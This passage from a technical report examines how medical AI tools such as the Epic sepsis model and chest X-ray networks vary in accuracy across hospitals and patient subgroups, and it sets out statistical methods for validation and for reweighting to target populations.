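The new version outperformed the old one at each of Wong's four sites, where the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Performance still varied between hospitals. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, because the model's specificity was 96% there and 83% at Michigan. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a single national threshold would not have suited both.

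Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that begin in hospital. The two sites with the lowest AUROC were tertiary centres, which treat the most complicated cases. Hospital routines also mattered, because the model is unreliable in the first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before a usable prediction existed, and the researchers excluded them from the results.

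It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local training, because Wong and colleagues had no version without it for comparison. The general version's AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts was within the range of the retrained versions, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the new method and definition. Settling this would require comparing both versions at the same hospital.

The definition of sepsis also affected the AUROC about as much as the choice of hospital did. At Mass General Brigham, the same predictions for the same patients had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions Dutta and colleagues used.

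Measuring accuracy per visit may overstate the accuracy of a tool that makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole visit for everyone else. Most patients without sepsis went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce the number of alerts staff receive, lowered the AUROC to 0.53 because early false alarms suppressed later, more timely alerts.

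Dutta and colleagues found better hourly results, with an AUROC of 0.84 for the same eight-hour period, but their hospitals had retrained the model and the team combined the predictions differently. Staff at Wong's four sites could see the alerts, which could have affected the results there. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model could help create the labels that count its predictions as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. None of the three teams measured whether the alerts saved lives.

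### Inside and outside the place of development

Sepsis may be an unusually difficult case. The broadest evidence comes from *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, the review mentioned earlier of 171 studies of approved or deployed models. It compares the models' accuracy (the share of all cases they classified correctly) with that of clinicians who judged the same cases.

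| | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% |
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Different country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |

AI clearly outperformed clinicians where it was developed, but elsewhere the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance.

The last two rows come from different studies rather than from the same models tested at different sites, so the nine-point gap in the AI's accuracy could partly reflect different diseases, older models or harder cases. The comparison with clinicians is somewhat more robust because the AI and the clinicians judged the same cases within each study, and the clinicians' accuracy was nearly the same in both rows. The review pools studies from more than two decades, and some models may appear in it several times.

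The studies covered 209,772 patients. Of the 164 studies that reported a location, 47 used patients from China and 31 from the United States. High-income countries supplied 62.2% of the patient groups, upper-middle-income countries 32.9% and lower-middle-income countries 4.9%. About 49% of patients were White and 43% Asian, although the team inferred race from the country when a study didn't report it. The team excluded another 339 studies of mature models because they gave too little information about patients or performance.

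The team's main finding, which it calls a "performance parity paradox", is that AI loses its lead over clinicians among under-represented groups but does not do significantly worse than the clinicians. The team argues that a tool that only matches a competent clinician could still be valuable in places with few specialists, so developers should adapt models to local conditions instead of waiting for one that works everywhere.

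That reading is plausible, but the evidence that AI matches clinicians is weak. In lower-middle-income countries, AI was right in 76.7% of cases and clinicians in 82.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but only about eight studies came from those countries, so a real gap could easily have gone undetected. The team warns that matching clinicians may mean little where overwork and poor equipment have lowered clinicians' performance. It wants models tested against objective clinical standards before hospitals use them.

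### Whether a model should work everywhere

Some researchers think developers are wrong to aim for models that work everywhere. Futoma and colleagues (2020) defend models that work well in one place in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) question external validation in *All models are local*. Developers usually choose an outside dataset because it is available, and a good result on it supports a claim only about that hospital's patients in that period.

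Youssef and colleagues most emphasise what they call operational inputs, such as orders for tests and drugs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care as well as the patient's biology. They write that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. In their view, a model that uses such inputs perhaps should not generalise. The Epic model is an example, since its inputs include drugs given and procedures done.

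Their alternative is recurring local validation. Each hospital would first test the model on its own past records, then run it in silent mode, recording its predictions without showing them to staff. The hospital would then adjust the model to the local data, switch it on, and repeat the tests for as long as the model was in use. They borrow this routine from technology companies, which monitor and update their models continuously.

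Van Calster and colleagues agree that a model's validation is never final, because patients, measurements and medical practice vary between places and change over time. Good results at dozens of hospitals would not guarantee success at the next one. Youssef and colleagues think external validation may be unnecessary, but Van Calster and colleagues want more of it, at many sites, to measure how much performance varies. Like Collins and colleagues, they recommend testing a model at every hospital that adopts it, and they also recommend monitoring it afterwards.

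The disagreement is partly about who needs to know how a model will perform. A hospital that can test the model itself needs only its own results. A developer choosing where to sell the model, or a regulator deciding whether to approve it, needs an estimate for hospitals that have not tested it. Liu and colleagues think the Epic model's problems might have been avoidable if the developer could have predicted its performance across the country.

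There is a strong case for retesting a model even at a hospital where it has done well. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the original Epic model's alerts around the start of the pandemic. The model flagged 9% of patients each day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, probably because they had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been right, but staff still had to respond to them.

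### Hospitals and groups too small to test

Local testing is hardest for the hospitals that differ most from the training data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 11,215 visits and 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months, barely reaching the minimum. Under the strictest of the three sepsis definitions, they had only 19 cases.

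Retraining takes far more data than testing. Mass General Brigham retrained the Epic model on about 250,000 visits from across its group. At their current rate, the two small hospitals would need about ten years to collect that many, and the early records would be out of date by then. They could instead use a version retrained on the whole group's data, which performed well at the two hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.89. An independent rural hospital doesn't belong to such a group. Youssef and colleagues argue that even small amounts of local data can help to adapt a model, and they cite one that researchers adjusted for COVID-19 with data from the first weeks of the pandemic.

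Even big hospitals can have too few patients from some groups to test a model's fairness reliably. In the Wong team's data, Michigan recorded 45 Hispanic patients with sepsis in four months, and Oregon recorded 53 Black patients in 17 months. MetroHealth had more than 100,000 visits in about a year but only 30 Asian patients with sepsis. After adjusting for the groups' different rates of sepsis, the team found no sign that the model was unfair to any group, but with so few patients it could have missed all but a large difference.

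Testing also requires staff who can do it. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this purpose, according to Fierce Healthcare. It also warned that hospitals may be unable to test complex models themselves, which would shift responsibility to developers. Rural hospitals often lack analysts, so the invented company would probably have to run the tests itself.

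Another weakness of monitoring after launch is that a useful model changes patients' outcomes. If an alert leads a nurse to start treatment early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. Van Calster and colleagues point out that no one can observe what would have happened without the treatment. A silent test avoids this problem, but a hospital that already relies on an earlier model may be unwilling to switch it off, as was the case at Wong's four sites.

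Suppose the company runs its tool silently for a year at a rural hospital with 3,000 admissions, of which 120 involve sepsis. If the tool flags 96 of the 120, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 73% to 87%. Pooling four such hospitals would narrow the range to 76% to 84%. But if sensitivity were 60% at one of the four and 87% at the other three, the pooled figure would still be about 80%.

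## How accuracy changes for patient subgroups that are rare or absent

A pooled figure can hide poor accuracy in a group of patients, just as it can hide poor accuracy at one hospital. A model's overall sensitivity is the average of its sensitivity in each subgroup, weighted by the subgroup's share of the ill patients, so a small subgroup barely affects it. Suppose 2% of the company's 20,000 test admissions are people taking drugs that suppress the immune system, such as transplant recipients, and sepsis is as common among them as among everyone else. They account for 20 of the 1,000 sepsis cases. If the tool finds 10 of those 20 and 790 of the other 980, its sensitivity is 50% in the subgroup and 80% overall.

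Training has the same weakness because log loss is an average over all patients, and a subgroup that makes up 2% of them contributes only a small part of it. A change that slightly improves predictions for the other 98% can lower the average even if it makes predictions for the subgroup much worse.

### Four causes of a gap

The company's records contain only about 100 sepsis cases in people with suppressed immune systems, and a model learns less reliably from fewer examples. In *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation*, researchers trained networks to outline the prostate on MRI scans, using training sets with different shares of Black and White patients. They tested each network on 32 matched pairs. The accuracy gap between Black and White patients was statistically significant only when the training set had no Black patients, but with so few pairs the researchers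 could easily have missed a moderate gap in the other networks.

Another cause is that the same sign can mean different things in different patients. Drugs that suppress the immune system can prevent a fever, so a normal temperature is less reassuring in a transplant recipient than in other patients. A model that interprets temperature the same way for everyone will mostly learn what it means for the majority of patients.

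The subgroup's inputs or labels may also be less accurate, as with pulse oximeters on darker skin or illnesses that hospitals under-record. Wrong labels do more harm when the model can tell the groups apart. In experiments in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabeled a random 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy. This did no significant harm when the network could not easily distinguish the groups, because it learned the correct pattern from the other group. The easier the groups were to distinguish, the more accuracy fell for the mislabeled group. Networks often can distinguish patient groups. According to *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, networks trained to diagnose disease from chest, eye and skin images also encoded patients' age, race and sex.

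Finally, an alert threshold that suits the majority may not suit the subgroup. Suppose sepsis affects 5% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, and a certain set of vital signs multiplies the odds of sepsis by four in both groups. An older patient with those signs has a 17% risk and a younger one has an 8% risk, so a tool with a 10% threshold raises an alert only for the older patient. Both risk estimates are correct, but the tool will miss a larger share of sepsis cases in younger patients than in older ones. It will also raise false alarms for a smaller share of the younger patients without sepsis.

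These causes call for different remedies, so a developer needs evidence to tell them apart.

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | The gap narrows as the developer adds more of the group's patients to the training data |
| Signs with a different meaning | A model built for the group alone outperforms the shared model on that group |
| Worse measurement | The gap changes when experts or a better device recheck the group's inputs and labels |
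| Shared threshold | Sensitivity is lower and specificity higher, or the reverse, while AUROC matches other groups |

The last pattern appears in *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, which describes a model that detects obstructed airways from chest X-rays. The model's sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower in Asian patients than in White patients, and its specificity was 14 points higher. Sensitivity was also 46 points lower at ages 18 to 44 than at 65 to 74, again with higher specificity. Obstruction was rarer in the Asian and younger groups, which fits the threshold explanation. Comparing each group's AUROC would be a better test, but an imperfect one, because AUROC also falls when a group's members all have similar risks.

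Worse measurement is the hardest cause to rule out. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found gaps by sex, age and race in a chest X-ray model trained on CheXpert. It then checked how often individual radiologists disagreed with the majority reading, found no group with markedly more disagreement, and concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause. That check would detect random errors but not a mistake that most radiologists make about the same patients, since they would then agree with one another.

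### The chest X-ray underdiagnosis study

The best-known evidence of subgroup gaps comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained a standard neural network separately on three American collections, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and then on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The test images came from the same collections, but no patient appeared in both training and testing.

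The team focused on the label "no finding", which means that software found no disease in the radiologist's report. It defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the network labeled "no finding", and it used the same threshold for all patients. If a hospital used such a network to sort X-rays by urgency, the underdiagnosed patients would go to the back of the queue.

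In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection with data on race and insurance, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and those on Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data. In ChestX-ray14, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The team thinks small numbers may partly explain this, because only 37 test images from patients over 80 had the "no finding" label. The images also came from an NIH hospital that admits only people with illnesses it is studying.

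The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false positives, in which the networks suspected disease in healthy patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective bias, because a network that was less accurate for a group would make more of both errors. They suggested that the networks were amplifying doctors' tendency to underdiagnose the same groups. However, using the same threshold for every group can also increase one error while reducing the other.

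### The reanalysis

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the study could not separate these explanations. The groups differed in age and in the proportion who were healthy. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7% of White patients and 9% of Black patients had no finding. Among women under 40, the figures were 15% and 21%. A network tends to give higher "no finding" scores to patients who resemble a mostly healthy group, so a single threshold for all groups will mislabel more of that group's ill patients as having no finding.

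Their other objection was that, if illness was under-recorded, the test labels would share any errors in the training labels, so a biased network could show no gap and an accurate one could show a gap. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also objected that the study had not dealt with confounding, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested the first objection. They trained one network on 76,205 CheXpert images and another of the same kind on 110,280 MIMIC-CXR images, all from White, Asian and Black patients. They set one threshold so that the network wrongly cleared 20% of all patients with a finding. They then resampled the original test images so that the racial groups were equal in size, similar in age and equally likely to have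 the disease. The networks stayed the same, so any change in the gap came from the mix of test patients. They did the same for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The table shows each result before and after resampling.

| Result | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a finding whom the network cleared, CheXpert | 20%, then 20% | 23%, then 20% |
| Patients with a finding whom the network cleared, MIMIC-CXR | 19%, then 20% | 25%, then 21% |
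| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, CheXpert | 77%, then 78% | 71%, then 72% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 84%, then 85% | 79%, then 80% |

The "no finding" gap disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from six points to one in MIMIC-CXR. Even in the original test sets, the AUROC for "no finding" was almost the same for Black and White patients, so the network ranked patients in both groups about equally well. When the team tested each network on the other collection, the gaps hardly changed, which suggests they came from the test patients rather than from anything peculiar to one training set. But the same software had labeled both collections, so the two networks could also share a fault.

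The pleural effusion gap remained after the correction. In CheXpert, the networks seemed slightly worse for Black patients, with an AUROC of 0.85 versus 0.87 for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients, and they had fewer false alarms (16% versus 22%). The gap in MIMIC-CXR looks more like a threshold problem.

The reanalysis explains most of the gap in "no finding" between Black and White patients, but that doesn't make patients safer. In the Boston hospital's actual mix of patients, the network wrongly reported "no finding" for 25% of Black patients with a finding and 19% of White patients with one. Glocker and colleagues accept that such shifts would have important clinical consequences. The explanation does affect the remedy, since a developer can adjust for a different mix of patients but has to relabel images if the diagnoses are wrong. The reanalysis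 also left out Hispanic patients and did not compare insurance or age groups, and a balanced test set can't correct wrong labels.

Some accuracy gaps between subgroups remain even when the test set is balanced. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia-detection network with a higher AUROC and specificity for men, although the test set had equal numbers of men and women and of ill and well patients. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* reports mostly modest differences between the sexes, chiefly in specificity, for GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

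### Skin images and heart scans

Public collections of skin images have grown quickly without filling their gaps. Researchers at University Hospital Basel combined more than 1.1 million images from 29 public datasets into one searchable map, according to Gesund.at's *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt* (2026). Few images showed children or people with the two darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. New datasets added less and less information because many contain similar cases.

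Tests on darker skin are often too small to be conclusive. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, four apps, including ChatGPT, gave the right diagnosis for 25.0% of images of the lightest skin types, 22.1% of the middle types and 18.4% of the darkest. Each figure comes from 136 answers, so chance could easily explain the difference. The apps did badly on all skin types.

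*Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* summarises a larger test from 2025, in which ChatGPT-4o assessed 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. For melanoma, both sensitivity and specificity were significantly lower in skin types III to VI than in lighter skin. A poorly placed threshold alone would have lowered one and raised the other, so the model was probably worse at recognising melanoma in those patients. Skin colour itself may not be the reason. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the literature makes it hard to separate the effects of pigmentation from those of lesion type, body site, imaging method and patient selection.

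Researchers have studied the causes more closely in heart scans. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic study of race and sex bias*, trained networks to outline the heart's chambers and muscle on MRI scans, varying the mix of patients in the training data. They found significant gaps in accuracy by race but none by sex. Doctors use these outlines to measure how well the heart pumps, so errors can affect a diagnosis. Mastrodicasa and van Assen (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for cardiac imaging is ready for widespread clinical use*, cite research in which racial gaps in outlining accuracy led to more misclassified heart failure among minority patients.

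In the later study *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the racial gap. Their pool included 4,928 UK Biobank participants whose hearts experts had outlined by hand, and only 238 were Black. The team matched 218 of these Black participants by age and sex with 218 White participants and trained a network to tell the two groups apart. The network was right for 96% of whole scans but only 55% of scans cropped to the heart, which is close to guessing. When the team blurred the heart and left the rest visible, the network was right 91% of the time.

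The differences were therefore mostly in image artefacts and in areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin. The Black participants had a higher average body mass index (28.6 compared with 26.9), which the matching did not control for. Training the outlining networks on cropped scans reduced the racial gap but did not remove it. This suggests that a model can be less accurate for a rare group because the group's images differ in ways unrelated to the organ the doctor is examining.

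### Groups absent from the data

A developer can roughly estimate a model's accuracy for a rare group but has no data from which to estimate it for an absent one. If the company followed MIMIC-IV and excluded everyone under 18, it could not calculate its tool's sensitivity in children, because its data would contain no cases in children. The tool would still give a child a score if a rural hospital used it on a ward that admits both adults and children. A heart rate of 130 is normal in a baby and alarming in an adult, so the tool would probably score many healthy babies as ill.

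Such scores are extrapolations, and the data can't show which extrapolation is right. Suppose the company's records stop at age 80, and the risk of sepsis is 2% at 40, 4% at 60 and 8% at 80. One model might continue the doubling and predict 16% for a 100-year-old, while another might level off at 8%. Both models would fit the data equally well and get the same result in the internal test.

Models built for adults partly carry over to children. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested a commercial adult tool on children's X-rays. New thresholds chosen for children improved its results, especially in younger children, so some of what the tool had learned was useful for them. But the researchers needed children's X-rays to discover this and to set the thresholds. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, write that models trained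 only on adults transfer poorly to children because disease looks different in children. The first large public collection for detecting chest disease in children dates from 2023 and has 9,125 images, compared with 377,110 in MIMIC-CXR.

Health services may adopt a tool even when its training data lack a patient subgroup. In 2025 Spain's Basque Country was preparing to introduce Quantus Skin, a skin cancer tool, in its public clinics after an investment of €1.6 million. According to Civio's *¿Lunar o cáncer?* (2025), the developer trained the tool only on white patients, and it misses about one melanoma in three. Results from white patients can't show whether it would do better or worse on dark skin.

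### Overlapping and unrecorded groups

Checking one feature at a time can miss a gap that affects a combination of features. Suppose a tool is tested on 400 patients with sepsis, 100 in each of four groups.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% found | 90% found | 80% found |
| Women | 90% found | 70% found | 80% found |
| Both sexes | 80% found | 80% found | 80% found |

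The tool's sensitivity is 80% for men, women, younger patients and older patients, yet it misses three in ten younger men and older women.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues checked combinations of patient attributes and often found larger gaps. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, the network underdiagnosed Hispanic women more than white women. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a similar result for a newer kind of model that learns from images and text together. The model's underdiagnosis rate in MIMIC differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Disease is much more common at 80 than at 30, so the objection about the mix of test patients applies here too.

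Groups defined by several characteristics at once can contain very few patients. Combining MIMIC-CXR's two sexes, five age bands, six racial groups and three insurance types gives 180 groups. Native Americans make up 0.29% of the patients with a recorded race, and people under 20 make up 2.2% of the images. If race and age were unrelated, a test set of 36,421 images would include about two images of Native American patients under 20. The team left out any group with 15 or fewer members.

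Developers can't measure a model's accuracy for a patient group if the data doesn't record who belongs to it. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* identifies the lack of skin tone labels in large image collections as a key obstacle to improving AI for darker skin. In MIMIC-CXR, the hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients who went to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays have neither.

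Types of disease can also be hidden groups, because one label often covers several. "Sepsis" may mean an infection that began in the lungs, the bladder or a surgical wound, and a tool could detect one well and another badly. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, for example, reports that two commercial systems found 80% and 89% of the 353 lung nodules or masses in CT scans of 102 patients. The systems did worse on nodules near the centre of the chest, on patients with several nodules and on large masses with unusual shapes. The radiologists had more trouble with faint, hazy nodules. A radiologist who knew only a system's overall sensitivity would not know to look carefully at the centre of the chest.

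One response is to use an algorithm to search for groups on which a model performs badly. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers tested a network that detects an enlarged heart. Sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded features, and differed significantly in 6 of 17. The groups the algorithm found had larger gaps. In the worst of them, the network diagnosed an enlarged heart far too often, and its AUROC differed by 0.188 from its AUROC for other patients. Such a search will find some bad results by chance, so developers need to confirm each group in new patients. Someone also has to work out what the group's members have in common before doctors can act on the finding.

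### How many patients a subgroup test needs

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of ill patients in the group. If the true sensitivity is p and the group has n ill patients, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The table applies this to a sensitivity of 85% in the group taking immune-suppressing drugs, assuming that 5% of the group has sepsis and the group makes up 2% of admissions.

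| Ill patients in the group | Margin of error | Patients needed in the group | Admissions needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±16 points | 400 | 20,000 |
| 100 | ±7 points | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 196 | ±5 points | 3,920 | 196,000 |
| 400 | ±3.5 points | 8,000 | 400,000 |

A margin of five points would require almost a full year of admissions at all ten hospitals. The company's test set has only 20 cases, which gives a margin of 16 points. The formula is also rough with so few cases. If the tool found 17 of the 20, a more accurate method would put its true sensitivity between about 64% and 95%.

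Published tests often have too few positive cases to measure accuracy precisely in subgroups. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* describes a test on 940 patients, of whom 21 had a collapsed lung and 42 had fluid in the lungs. The margin of error for collapsed lungs would be about 15 points even before dividing the patients by age or sex. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Among women whose scans came from Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI than without it, but that figure is based on 35 cases, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to 14 points.

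The usual margin-of-error formula fails if the tool finds every case, because it gives a margin of zero. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If the true chance of missing a case is q, the chance of missing none in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so a developer who sees no misses in n cases can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. If the tool found all 20 cases in a subgroup, it could still be missing up to about 15% of such patients. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the developer would need about 300 cases with no misses.

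A perfect score in a small subgroup can be very uncertain. In *Advancing diagnostic equity through artificial intelligence chest radiograph screening for osteoporosis*, a model had a sensitivity of 100% among underweight women aged 50 and over. The group had 24 women, and the published figures imply that only eight of them had osteoporosis. The researchers' range for the true sensitivity goes down to 63%.

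### Testing many subgroups

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. When they test many subgroups, some will pass by chance. If a model worked equally well in 29 independent subgroups, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%. The figure would be somewhat different for overlapping subgroups, which are not independent. In the study of enlarged hearts, chance would produce about one significant result in 17 subgroups, so the six found are unlikely to all be due to chance.

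The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.17% for each of 29 tests. The team that tested the airway model used a refinement called the Holm method, and its gaps for Asian and younger patients were large enough to remain statistically significant. Correction also makes real gaps harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% in one group to 75% in another, a developer needs about 250 ill patients in each group, or about 500 with the correction for 29 tests.

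In small groups, missing a real gap in accuracy is a bigger danger than finding a false one. Suppose the tool's sensitivity is 85% in general but 75% in patients taking immune-suppressing drugs. With 20 cases and no correction for multiple comparisons, the difference would be significant only if the tool missed at least seven, which would happen about one time in five. Otherwise, the company could truthfully report that it had found no significant difference. A significant result would exaggerate the gap, because missing seven of 20 cases gives a measured sensitivity of 65%, 20 points below the general figure instead of 10.

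The company could reduce both problems by choosing a few subgroups in advance, on medical grounds, and collecting enough cases in each. It should also publish the range of plausible values for every group and the smallest gap its test was likely to detect. With 20 cases in a group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if sensitivity in that group fell from 85% to about 58%.

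## Estimating performance for patients who were not sampled

A developer that has too few cases from a group often still knows how common the group is, from a census or hospital admission figures. If its test data include at least some of these patients, it can use the group's share of the population to estimate how the model would perform across the whole target population.

### Importance weights

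Suppose 95% of the patients in the company's test data are urban and 5% are rural, while the target population is 70% urban and 30% rural. The tool gives the wrong answer for 10% of urban patients and 20% of rural ones. Its error rate in the test data is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%. In the target population it would be 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 20% = 13%.

The company can get the second figure from its own test patients by counting some more heavily than others. A patient's importance weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the data. Here the weight is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, for urban patients and 0.30 / 0.05, or 6, for rural ones.

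To see why this works in general, let P(x) be the share of patients of kind x in the data, Q(x) their share in the target population, and e(x) the model's error rate for them. The weight is w(x) = Q(x) / P(x), and P(x) cancels when the company adds up the weighted errors over all kinds of patient:

Σ P(x) × w(x) × e(x) = Σ Q(x) × e(x)

The left side is the weighted error in the data and the right side is the error in the target population. They are equal only if e(x) is the same inside and outside the data. The rural patients at the city hospitals must be typical of the region's rural patients in their inputs and outcomes, so the variables used for weighting must explain which patients end up in the data. The data must also have common support, meaning that P(x) is above zero for every kind of patient in the target population, because the weights are calculated by dividing by P(x).

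Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, prove this result for medical prediction models, including models that have learned the wrong relation between inputs and outcome. Weighting matters only for variables linked to the size of the error. If the tool were wrong for 10% of both urban and rural patients, weighting by location would not change the estimated error rate. In their simulation, the patients whose outcomes were hardest to predict were rarer in the data than in the target population. The estimated average squared error was 22.5 without weights and 45.8 with them, which matched the true value.

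With more variables, a developer can estimate the weights by training a second model to tell the two populations apart. Suppose the company combines 1,000 of its test patients with a random sample of 1,000 admissions from the ten hospitals. The combined set has 300 rural patients from the region and 50 from the test data, so the odds that a rural patient comes from the region are 6 to 1, and each rural test patient gets a weight of 6. The company needs the regional patients' inputs for this, but not their outcomes.

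Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few patients count for a lot. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would carry about the same information:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 test patients, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (950 × 0.74² + 50 × 6²), or about 430. The margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points for the unweighted error of 10.5% and about 3.6 for the weighted error of 13%, mostly because only 50 patients represent the rural population.

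### Patients missing from the data

If the test data had no rural patients, the rural weight would be 0.30 / 0, which is undefined. The company would know the tool's error rate for only 70% of the target population. The overall error rate could be from 7%, if the tool were right about every rural patient, to 37%, if it were wrong about all of them.

With only a few rural patients in the sample, weights could be calculated, but the estimate would be unreliable. If five of 1,000 patients were rural, each would have a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would fall to about 54. One more mistake on a rural patient would raise the estimated error for the whole region by six percentage points.

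The same thing can happen with combinations of features. The data may include rural patients and people over 85 but nobody who is both. Such gaps become more likely as the company weights on more variables, and estimates become less precise even when there are no gaps. Suppose a yes-or-no feature applies to 50% of patients in the data and 70% in the target population. Weighting on that feature alone reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 patients to 862. Weighting on ten independent features like it reduces the effective size to 227, and weighting on twenty reduces it to about 51.

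*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends choosing a smaller set of variables before weighting. However, if the company drops a variable that affects which patients were sampled, the weights no longer correct for it.

Another option is to limit the largest weights. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that this can help even when a developer knows the weights exactly, because weighting reduces bias but increases variance. If the company capped the rural weight at 3, its effective sample size would rise from 430 to about 750, but its estimate of the error would fall to 11.8%, which is too low.

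### Working from published averages

A developer often can't get even the input data for patients elsewhere. El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023) point out in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* that published averages are sometimes available instead. El-Hay and Yanover (2022) proposed weighting a developer's own patients until their averages match those reported for another population, then measuring the model's performance on the weighted patients.

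Many sets of weights can produce the same averages, so these methods need a rule for choosing one. A common rule, entropy balancing, picks the set with the most even weights. According to *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026), this works only if the true weights follow a particular mathematical form. The paper proposes a more flexible alternative and a statistical test of whether the chosen form fits.

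Averages can also hide important differences between hospitals' patients. Two hospitals could both have a mean patient age of 60, even if nearly all patients at one are about 60 while half at the other are about 40 and half about 80. A company that matched hospitals only on mean age would treat these two as the same.

### An upper bound on the error

All these methods assume that the developer knows which variables affect selection. Liu and colleagues assume, more realistically, that an auditor knows only some of them. Their method estimates an upper bound on the model's error in the target population instead of the error itself.

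The auditor needs two kinds of information about the target population. For at least one variable that affects selection, such as age or income, the auditor needs individual records, which a census may supply. For all the other variables that might affect selection, the mean and variance are enough. The auditor doesn't need anyone's outcome, or the full set of inputs to the model. The bound is then

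error in the target population ≤ average over the data of (w × φ × loss)

where the loss is the model's error on one patient, by any measure that is never negative. The first factor, w, is the ordinary importance weight for the variables the auditor has records on. The second, φ (phi), allows for the other selection variables. Suppose income also affects who reaches the city hospitals. The company knows its own patients' incomes but not how many of the region's rural patients are poor.

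| | Share of target population | Error, poorer patients | Error, other patients | Error, all patients in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 70% | 18% | 8% | 10% |
| Rural | 30% | 30% | 15% | 20% |

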